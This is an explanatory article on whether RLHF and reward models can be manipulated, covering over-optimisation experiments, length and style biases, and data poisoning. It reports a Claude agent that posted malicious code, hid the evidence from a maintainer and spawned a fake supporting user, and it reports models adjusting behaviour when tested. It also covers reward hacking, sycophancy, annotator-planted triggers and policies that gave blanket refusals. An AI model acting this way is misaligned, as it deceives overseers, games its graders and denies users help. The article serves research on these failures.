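# Can Human Feedback and Reward Models Be Manipulated? The Evidence Behind Calling RLHF Fragile

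## How models are trained on human feedback, and what calling it fragile means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Nobody can write a formula for that reward for a chatbot, because a good answer has to be accurate, clear, tactful and much else. But people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF converts those preferences into a number that a computer can maximise. Paul Christiano and his co-authors popularised the standard version in 2017, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made RLHF famous.

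Critics call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fragile because answers can mislead the people who rate them, and because a language model can exploit errors in the reward model, which is trained to imitate those people. The point in training where each failure occurs depends on the details of the procedure.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model starts as a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition 29 November 2026) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about Florida politics, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other later training, answers in two sentences. Developers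 first train the base model on examples of questions with good answers, then apply RLHF to the resulting model.

Developers have the language model under training, usually called the policy, generate two or more answers to each prompt in a set. A rater then marks the better one. Raters may be paid annotators or ordinary users of a product, though users mostly leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Each comparison yields a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

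People are too slow and expensive to rate the huge number of answers that reinforcement learning requires, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. It is usually a copy of the language model, altered to output a score $r(x,y)$ for an answer instead of more text. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

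$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, write the standard loss, the quantity that training makes small, as an average over the dataset of comparisons $\mathcal{D}$:

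$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The difference of 1 implies a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, that a rater prefers the first answer. The comparison adds about 0.31 to the loss if the rater does prefer it and about 1.31 if the rater picks the other, in which case training narrows the difference between the scores. Scores of 12 and 11 would imply the same 73% because only the difference counts, so a high score by itself doesn't guarantee that an answer is good.

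The last step trains the policy $\pi_\phi$ to write answers that score well, minus a penalty for straying from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from comparisons of fairly ordinary answers, so its scores for strange ones are unreliable. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that language models trained without the penalty often produce nonsense.

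The choice of $\beta$ strongly affects how often the trained policy writes the higher-scoring answer. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the starting model writes each of the two answers above half the time, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained policy writes the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, the same as the predicted share of raters who prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$ it writes that answer about 99.995% of the time, even though roughly one rater in four would prefer the other. The formula has this effect whether or not the preference is sensible.

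Several algorithms use human feedback to shape a model's answers. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model and makes high-scoring answers more likely, in small steps. DPO (direct preference optimisation) is designed to optimise the same objective without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) learns from single answers labelled good or bad, which suits thumbs-up data. Best-of-N samples N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. A researcher can therefore increase the optimisation pressure on a reward model just by raising N.

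In practice, developers often repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the updated policy's answers. Casper and colleagues write that doing this too often wastes labels, while doing it too rarely lets the policy drift toward answers that the reward model scores incorrectly.

### Three rewards

The word "reward" can mean three things here, and much confusion about RLHF comes from not separating them. The true reward is what the developers want, such as a correct and useful answer. The human rating is what a rater records. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, which in RLHF is usually the reward model's output. Developers use ratings as a substitute for the true reward, and the proxy reward as a substitute for ratings.

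Ratings diverge from the true reward when raters cannot see or cannot judge what matters. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same to the raters as a grasp. In another experiment they cite, people checking machine-written summaries had full information and no time limit, but still missed more than half of the critical errors.

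The reward model can go wrong even when the ratings are good, because many scoring rules fit the same finite set of comparisons. Hahm and colleagues point out that a comparison records which answer is better but not why. If the better answers in the data are also longer, a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher will predict the choices quite well.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly an evaluator prefers one answer to another. Casper and colleagues imagine an evaluator who always values type A answers at 1. The same evaluator values type B answers at 10 in 40% of cases but overlooks their merit in the other 60% and values them at 0. The evaluator's values for B average 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry reward model would score A higher, by about 0.4. Giving each answer a single score also hides disagreement among raters, because it treats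 that disagreement as noise. The studies that Casper and colleagues collected report agreement rates of 63% to 77%, among annotators or between annotators and researchers.

Users ultimately experience the gap between the true reward and the proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this the proxy gap and define it as the true reward minus the proxy reward for a given answer. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without achieving what it was meant to measure. Over-optimisation occurs when training or selection optimises the proxy so strongly that the true reward falls. Wang and colleagues attribute this fall to the policy producing kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data. A high score tends to go with real quality early in training, but this association fails for the unfamiliar outputs that strong optimisation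 leads to.

The remedy depends on which step failed. Collecting more comparisons can correct a reward model that predicts its raters' preferences poorly, but if the raters themselves are mistaken, it only makes the model reproduce their mistakes more accurately.

### The critics

The 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues, which has more than thirty authors, is the early systematic statement of the case against RLHF. They sort its problems by the stage at which they arise (feedback, reward model or policy) and then by whether better practice could fix them. They call a problem "tractable" if improved methods within RLHF could deal with it, and "fundamental" if solving it would require a method other than RLHF. They count careless mistakes by raters and malicious raters as tractable. The fundamental problems include people's inability to evaluate difficult work, the fact that their evaluations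 can be gamed, and the hacking of imperfect proxies. They concede that the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp.

Their conclusion was milder than "fragile" might suggest. They recommended defence in depth, meaning several safety measures that do not all fail in the same way, with RLHF as one of them. They also credited RLHF with reducing reward hacking compared with reward functions that engineers write by hand, so a claim that RLHF is fragile should state what it is being compared with. They had little evidence on some of the points now in dispute. They wrote that it was unclear how much RLHF causes sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests) and how feasible an attack by annotators would be.

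Christiano, who developed RLHF at OpenAI, has recently criticised it. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. From 9 to 11 November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists the first evening as "AI alignment: What's working and what's not". Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and Hinton called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", arguing that training gives a model an incentive to score well and does not teach it to help people. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a further point from the last evening, that models can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they infer the evaluator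 is looking for.

Christiano's main illustration came from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. In Field's account, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software platform GitHub to complete a challenge, hid the evidence from the project's maintainer, and created a second agent that posed as a user to lend support. This behavior is alarming, but it is weak evidence about RLHF in particular, because nobody has shown that human ratings caused it rather than automatic scoring of tasks or another part of the agent's training.

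Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano as putting the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. That estimate rests on the speed of progress as well as on faults in training. In the summary by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published a few days after the lectures, fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

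### How much current models still depend on human preferences

Christiano's objection applies to any grader, and many graders now are not human. Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training", the work that turns a base model into a finished product. Post-training also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result by running the code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Reinforcement learning uses a growing share of the computing power that developers devote to leading models, and Lambert says the main innovation is in the verifiable kind.

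Most chatbot requests have no answer key. For such tasks, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the two dominant forms of supervision are preference comparisons and rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a good answer. In the rubric training described in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an AI judge assesses an answer on each criterion and combines the results into one reward, so the reward depends heavily on the quality of the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between tasks. Verifiable rewards are cheaper and less subjective in mathematics and code, while rubrics are best suited to partial credit, quality of explanation, safety and teaching.

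AI judges also supply many of the comparisons that people used to make. This saves some human labour, but people still influence the results because, as Casper and colleagues observe, the judges were trained on human-written data and follow instructions that people write. In three sets of experiments that the survey cites, people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. Wang and colleagues add that a policy can learn to exploit an AI judge's blind spots much as it would a person's. Automatic checks can miss invented reasoning, because a program that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess.

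Human preferences are no longer the only reward used in training, and probably not the one behind most recent gains in mathematics and programming. They still shape tone, style and helpfulness in conversation. Outsiders can't easily tell how large a part they play in any particular commercial model, because companies keep much of this work private.

### Four claims that share a name

People who call RLHF fragile may mean any of four things, and they often cite evidence for one to support another.

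Calling RLHF fragile can mean that reward models break under optimisation. This claim is about the link between human ratings and the proxy reward learned from them, so it could be true even if every rater were perfect. Researchers can test it by optimising harder against the proxy and checking whether the true reward, measured by a more trusted standard, falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

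The claim that raters have exploitable biases is about people, so researchers can test it without training a model. They can show raters pairs of answers and check whether they choose flattering, confident or long answers over correct ones.

A stronger claim is that training teaches models to mislead raters. Biased raters don't guarantee this, because the reward model may not learn the bias, the KL penalty may keep the policy from exploiting it, or raters may still prefer correct answers often enough to outweigh it. Testing the claim requires comparing how often raters accept a model's wrong answers as correct (the false positive rate) before and after training. A rise would show that the answers have become more misleading, but not that the model intends to deceive anyone.

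The final claim, that dishonest raters can corrupt a model, concerns security. Casper and colleagues describe a hypothetical annotator who plants a hidden trigger by preferring harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears in the conversation. This is data poisoning, the deliberate placing of false or malicious examples or labels in training data. The risk depends on how many labels an attacker must control and whether ordinary quality checks would catch them. The other failures don't require an attacker, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it was too flattering.

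Experiments on these claims differ considerably in how well their results apply to real products. Some use human raters, while others use a language model, which is cheap and consistent but may have different weaknesses from a person's. In some studies the flaw arises on its own, while in others researchers introduce it deliberately, which can show that a failure is possible but not that it is common. Researchers may also simplify the pipeline by using a small model, best-of-N instead of training, or a single round of comparisons where a developer would collect several. A single round can make RLHF look worse than it is, since fresh ratings might have corrected the error, but it can also hide problems that build up only over repeated rounds.

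The robotic hand experiment did well on two of these counts, since it used human raters and nobody planned the flaw, but its task was much simpler than a modern chatbot's. Hahm and colleagues' experiments had nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They ran PPO and DPO on a seven-billion-parameter language model, but GPT-4.1 ranked the answers, with a survey of people as a check, and the researchers had trained the flaw into the policy beforehand.

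## Optimising against a reward model until quality falls

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI optimised a language model so hard against a reward model that people came to dislike what it wrote. They were using RLHF, with paid labellers and PPO, to train models to write short summaries of Reddit posts. Moderate optimisation worked well. Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples.

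The researchers then tested how far they could optimise against a reward model. They used an earlier one, trained on about three quarters as many comparisons as the final version, and trained a series of policies against it with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Their preference for the policy's summaries rose under light optimisation and fell under heavier optimisation, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The paper plots the peak but gives no figure for it. The policies the researchers finally adopted had KL divergences of 14 and 18 from their starting models, while the published examples of over-optimised summaries come from a policy at 250.

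In one of those examples, a man of 28 had posted about wanting to take up gymnastics, and the policy's summary read "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and a flatmate's rent follow much the same template, often ending in a plea for help spelled "pls halp". The gist of each post survives, as the researchers noted, but the policy wrote all the summaries in one strange style that scored well.

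The same pool of labellers supplied the training comparisons and judged the results, so a change in what people wanted can't explain the fall. The reward model failed to predict their judgements on summaries unlike those it was trained on. However, when Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N to optimise ROUGE, a standard hand-made measure of word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

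### A reward model in place of people

The 2020 experiment showed that the curve turns down, but it didn't measure what the turning point depends on. Measuring that would take many curves, each with many points, and every point would need enough human labels to detect a small difference in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper defined this model's score as the true quality and called the model the gold reward model.

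The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and recorded the gold score throughout. They set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and used the standard deviation of gold scores as the unit.

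They measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, because KL grows with the square of a small change in the policy. Two formulas fitted the gold reward $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ governs how quickly optimisation helps and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit erodes. The logarithm is natural, and the researchers fitted the two coefficients separately for each method. They chose the best-of-N formula using data only up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to N = 60,000.

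To find the best-of-N peak, set the slope of $\alpha d - \beta d^2$ to zero:

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(A caption in the original paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but that is where the peak lies and not how high it is.) Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The peak is then at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, with a gold reward of 1. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so a KL of 4 corresponds to an N of roughly 147. The same coefficients give the following values:

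| N | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, best-of-N sampling captures 90% of the possible gain with sixteen samples, and the gold reward falls slowly after its peak. It gets back to zero only at $d = 4$, which would take about 24 million samples per question.

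For reinforcement learning, the slope of $\alpha d - \beta d \log d$ is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$. Setting it to zero gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The exponential makes the location of this peak very sensitive to the quality of the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at $d \approx 2.7$, a KL of about 7. Halving $\beta$ moves it to $d \approx 20$, a KL of about 400, whereas the same change in the best-of-N formula only moves the KL at the peak from 1 to 4. These numbers illustrate the shape of the formulas and are not fitted values. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

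Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, since a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score. The KL axis is therefore not a common scale for both methods. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning eventually reached the higher gold peak.

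### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model is the obvious suspect, but it isn't enough. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score $\hat{x}$, the average gold score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

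If the noise varies as much as the gold score, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1, so half of the apparent gain is due to noise. Noise of this kind makes the reward model overstate progress, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average.

Gao and colleagues thought the reversal came mainly from the reward model's failures on answers unlike its training data. They associated the noise with $\alpha$ and these failures with $\beta$. This explanation fits the 2020 summaries, whose odd spelling and repeated complaints would have been rare in the comparisons.

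### Reward model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models suffered less from over-optimisation. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and the best attainable gold score rose. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit all the reward model sizes, so the benefit of a larger model came almost entirely from a slower decline in the gold score.

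More data helped too, though the coefficients didn't follow such clean curves. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one didn't improve the gold score, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons clearly did.

The 2022 experiments found that over-optimisation lessens as reward models and their training sets grow, but some later papers report the reverse. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites the experiments as showing that over-optimisation worsens. If that were true, a developer who paid for more labels would make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues' own experiment does show that a good reward model can still be fooled. They trained a language model to find gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored above GPT-5's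 answers.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from better answers than a 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable policy exploits a reward model faster, but it comes from only two model sizes, both from the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. The result on policy size is probably the least safe of their findings to apply to the models of 2026.

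Most surprisingly, the KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given KL divergence, although it raised the proxy score. The researchers tested this by running PPO with several penalty weights. The penalty also made the policy settle sooner, which had the same effect on quality as ending an unpenalised run early.

A penalty can therefore still prevent a severe loss of quality by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point, but it doesn't improve quality at any given distance. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result may depend heavily on training settings. PPO also restricts how much the policy changes at each step, so even their runs without a penalty had some restraint. They set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

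### From a gold model to human raters

It is unclear how far this applies to RLHF with people, because the gold standard was itself an imperfect reward model. The paper prints the answers that best-of-N selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a passage about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore rated the pothole above the sponge, and most people would surely disagree.

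A single riddle is weak evidence, since the fitted curves describe averages over many questions. The more general problem is that the experiment measures how badly a proxy imitates its labels, but not how far those labels differ from what developers want. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work. If raters approve of persuasive wrong answers, a proxy that imitated them perfectly would show no over-optimisation in this setup, yet the trained model would still mislead people.

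The size of the effect may not carry over either. The gold model shared an architecture with the proxies and never contradicted itself when labelling, which probably made it easier to imitate than a crowd of people who disagree. But developers can also use reward models far larger than the 12-million-parameter one in several of these experiments. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ therefore can't be used to predict the size of the effect in a commercial system. The hump itself is better supported, since it also appeared in the summarisation experiment, which used human labellers and no gold model.

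A developer can also stop training when quality peaks, and then misses only the further improvement that a better reward model would have allowed. It is hard to know when to stop, however, because the proxy score keeps rising after quality peaks. Labellers can compare snapshots of the policy during training, but that is slow and expensive.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported a check that took fewer resources than the gold-model experiments, which appeared a few months later. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only to score its outputs. The two gave similar average scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training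 gave higher scores. The policy had begun to exploit quirks that the second reward model didn't share. In tests with reward models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the larger ones were more robust, consistent with the gold-model results.

This check can signal a problem but can't rule one out, because both reward models learned from the same population of crowdworkers and may share blind spots. A policy that exploits a shared blind spot will raise both scores together. Bai and colleagues called the test inconclusive for this reason. A gap between the scores also doesn't prove that quality is falling, because the second score can lag behind the first while still rising.

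When crowdworkers compared snapshots of the policy, they found that it improved a good deal over training, but their ratings did not match the reward model's predictions. The reward model also became less reliable as the answers improved. It predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for answers from early models and 67% of the time for answers from the latest ones. Some of that drop is expected, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. The drop was also partly due to a lack of very good answers in the training data, so the team regularly collected new comparisons of its newest models' output.

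The Anthropic team also ran into over-optimisation unintentionally. Earlier in the project, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever users expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their data on harmful requests, for which crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies. The comparisons therefore included many examples of behaviour to avoid but showed very little about how to answer a difficult request thoughtfully. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored near the top of the range. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem. The KL penalty did not prevent it, and its weight was so small that the team suspected it might be unnecessary.

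### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this removes over-optimisation. They returned to the Reddit summaries and trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. For each method, they tried seven settings that control how strongly the loss keeps the model near its starting point. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

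With all three methods, quality again rose and then fell. As models moved further from their starting point, GPT-4 preferred their summaries more often at first, then less often. The models with the loosest constraints did best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse, so even a single pass through the full dataset was too much training for them.

The DPO loss depends on how much the preferred answer gains relative to the rejected one, so it can improve even while both become less likely. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected answer a tenth as likely, the loss improves as much as if the preferred answer had become five times as likely and the rejected one had not changed. Probabilities have to add up to one, so in the first case the lost probability goes to other answers, including many that no rater compared. Rafailov and colleagues blame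 over-optimisation on how little the loss constrains these probabilities. They also found that summaries improved at first as the preferred answer's probability fell, and got worse only once it had fallen past a certain point.

Larger models again over-optimised less. The smallest did so almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Correcting for summary length did not remove the over-optimisation. The usual training statistics were little help in spotting it, because among models of the same size, a model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers had no clear relation to how well it wrote.

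The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted these results surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which has the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in quality, but are not enough to determine which equation describes it. GPT-4 also judged quality in place of people, although the models had not been trained against it.

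Researchers are still working on the problem. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO models that write too much and repeat themselves meaninglessly, and proposes limiting how training can change a model's weights. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists a range of attempted fixes, including replacing the KL constraint, focusing the loss on selected words, and using an explicit reward model as a teacher.

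### How much room more data buys

The 2022 experiments left one practical question without a clean answer: how much further can a developer safely optimise after collecting more comparisons? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit and tested it on current models. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may use, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The average improvement $\Delta$ over the starting policy then satisfies

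$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution beats the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, and the bound comes from two limits on $m$. First, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, so the data can't identify the best of more than $2M$. Second, picking the best of $m$ answers produces a KL divergence of about $\log m$, so a tight limit on KL divergence also limits $m$. The lower of the two limits caps the gain. Once $K$ passes the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, further optimisation has no information left to use, and any errors in the proxy can only do harm.

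A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard, and the proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers varied the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and used best-of-N to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which accounted for 99% of the variation with the smallest proxy, against 57% for a straight line in $M$. A plain $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, but the square root fitted the larger ones better. The fit weakened only slightly when the researchers simulated realistic disagreement by adding random noise that flipped about a third of the labels.

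Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written. They did not test human preferences or train a policy, and a policy that changes during training might behave differently. Their results confirm that more data reduces over-optimisation, but the gains are discouragingly small. By the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on improvement by only about 40%. Doubling the number of labels adds roughly 0.7 to the KL divergence a policy can reach before quality starts to fall, whether the developer starts with a thousand labels or a million.

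## Reward models that score the wrong features of a text

The over-optimisation experiments measured how far quality falls but did not identify which features of an answer the policy exploits. To find those features, researchers give a trained reward model texts that differ in one respect, such as length or tone, and check whether the score changes when correctness does not.

### How much of the gain is length

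Language models usually write longer answers after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that this accounted for much of the improvement in reward, though earlier papers had mostly dismissed it as a side effect of PPO. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers from Stack Exchange's technical forums, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains synthetic conversations in which a language model wrote both replies and was told to make one of them unhelpful. Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

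To separate length from everything else, the researchers sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each bucket. Let $\bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}$ and $\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}}$ be the average scores in bucket $b$ before and after PPO, and $n_b$ the number of answers in it from both models. The gain at equal length is then

$$G = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)}{\sum_b n_b}$$

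They attributed the rest of the gain to longer answers. Suppose every short answer scores 0 and every long answer scores 1, both before and after training. If the share of long answers rises from 20% to 80%, the average score rises by 0.6, but $G$ is zero because answers of each length score the same as before.

| Dataset | Total gain in reward | Gain at equal length | Share of total | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
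|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT and Stack, the answers from before and after training barely overlapped in length, so there were few buckets to compare. The researchers repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT answers much closer to their original length. With the stronger penalty, the shares were 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack probably depended less on length because its answers were already near the length limit when training began.

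The win rates come from a second experiment, in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. OpenAI language models, used as simulated raters, compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's. The length-trained policies won these comparisons about as often as policies trained on a real reward model.

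A preference for long answers among such judges could explain only part of this result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a win rate of only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. Removing the KL penalty also cut the length-trained policy's win rate, to 53% and 51%. The researchers suspected that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to fill the extra space with description. Some of the longer answers may therefore have been better. It is still awkward for RLHF that a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons improved so little on a reward based only on length.

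The labels had a mild bias toward length. The longer answer won 56% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Most comparisons were hard to learn from, and the longer answer had won most of the ones that the reward models learned confidently.

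Balancing the data by length had mixed results. It worked well on Stack, where the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and the simulated raters preferred them to the standard PPO policy's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it reduced the reward model's accuracy to 53%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed.

### Biases in newer reward models

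Developers have since worked on length bias, and researchers have found other surface features that affect scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type among them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of the recent audits, tested five reward models. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which includes the top-scoring model on a major benchmark, and one came from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older model that the OpenAssistant project built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

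| Reward model | Concise right answer beats wrong one | Padded right answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer hedges | Agreement with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 50% | 84% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79% | 68% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 85% | 71% | 23 points | 24% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81% | 56% | 23 points | 58% |
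| Skywork Llama 8B | 75% | 68% | 27 points | 31% |

For the length test, a language model wrote right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, with the right ones averaging 171 words and the wrong ones 184, then expanded the right ones to an average of 477. The DeBERTa model preferred the right answer no more often than chance unless that answer was padded. All four newer models had the opposite bias, scoring a wrong answer above a right one more often when the right one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. A padded right solution is arguably worse than a concise one but still better than a wrong one.

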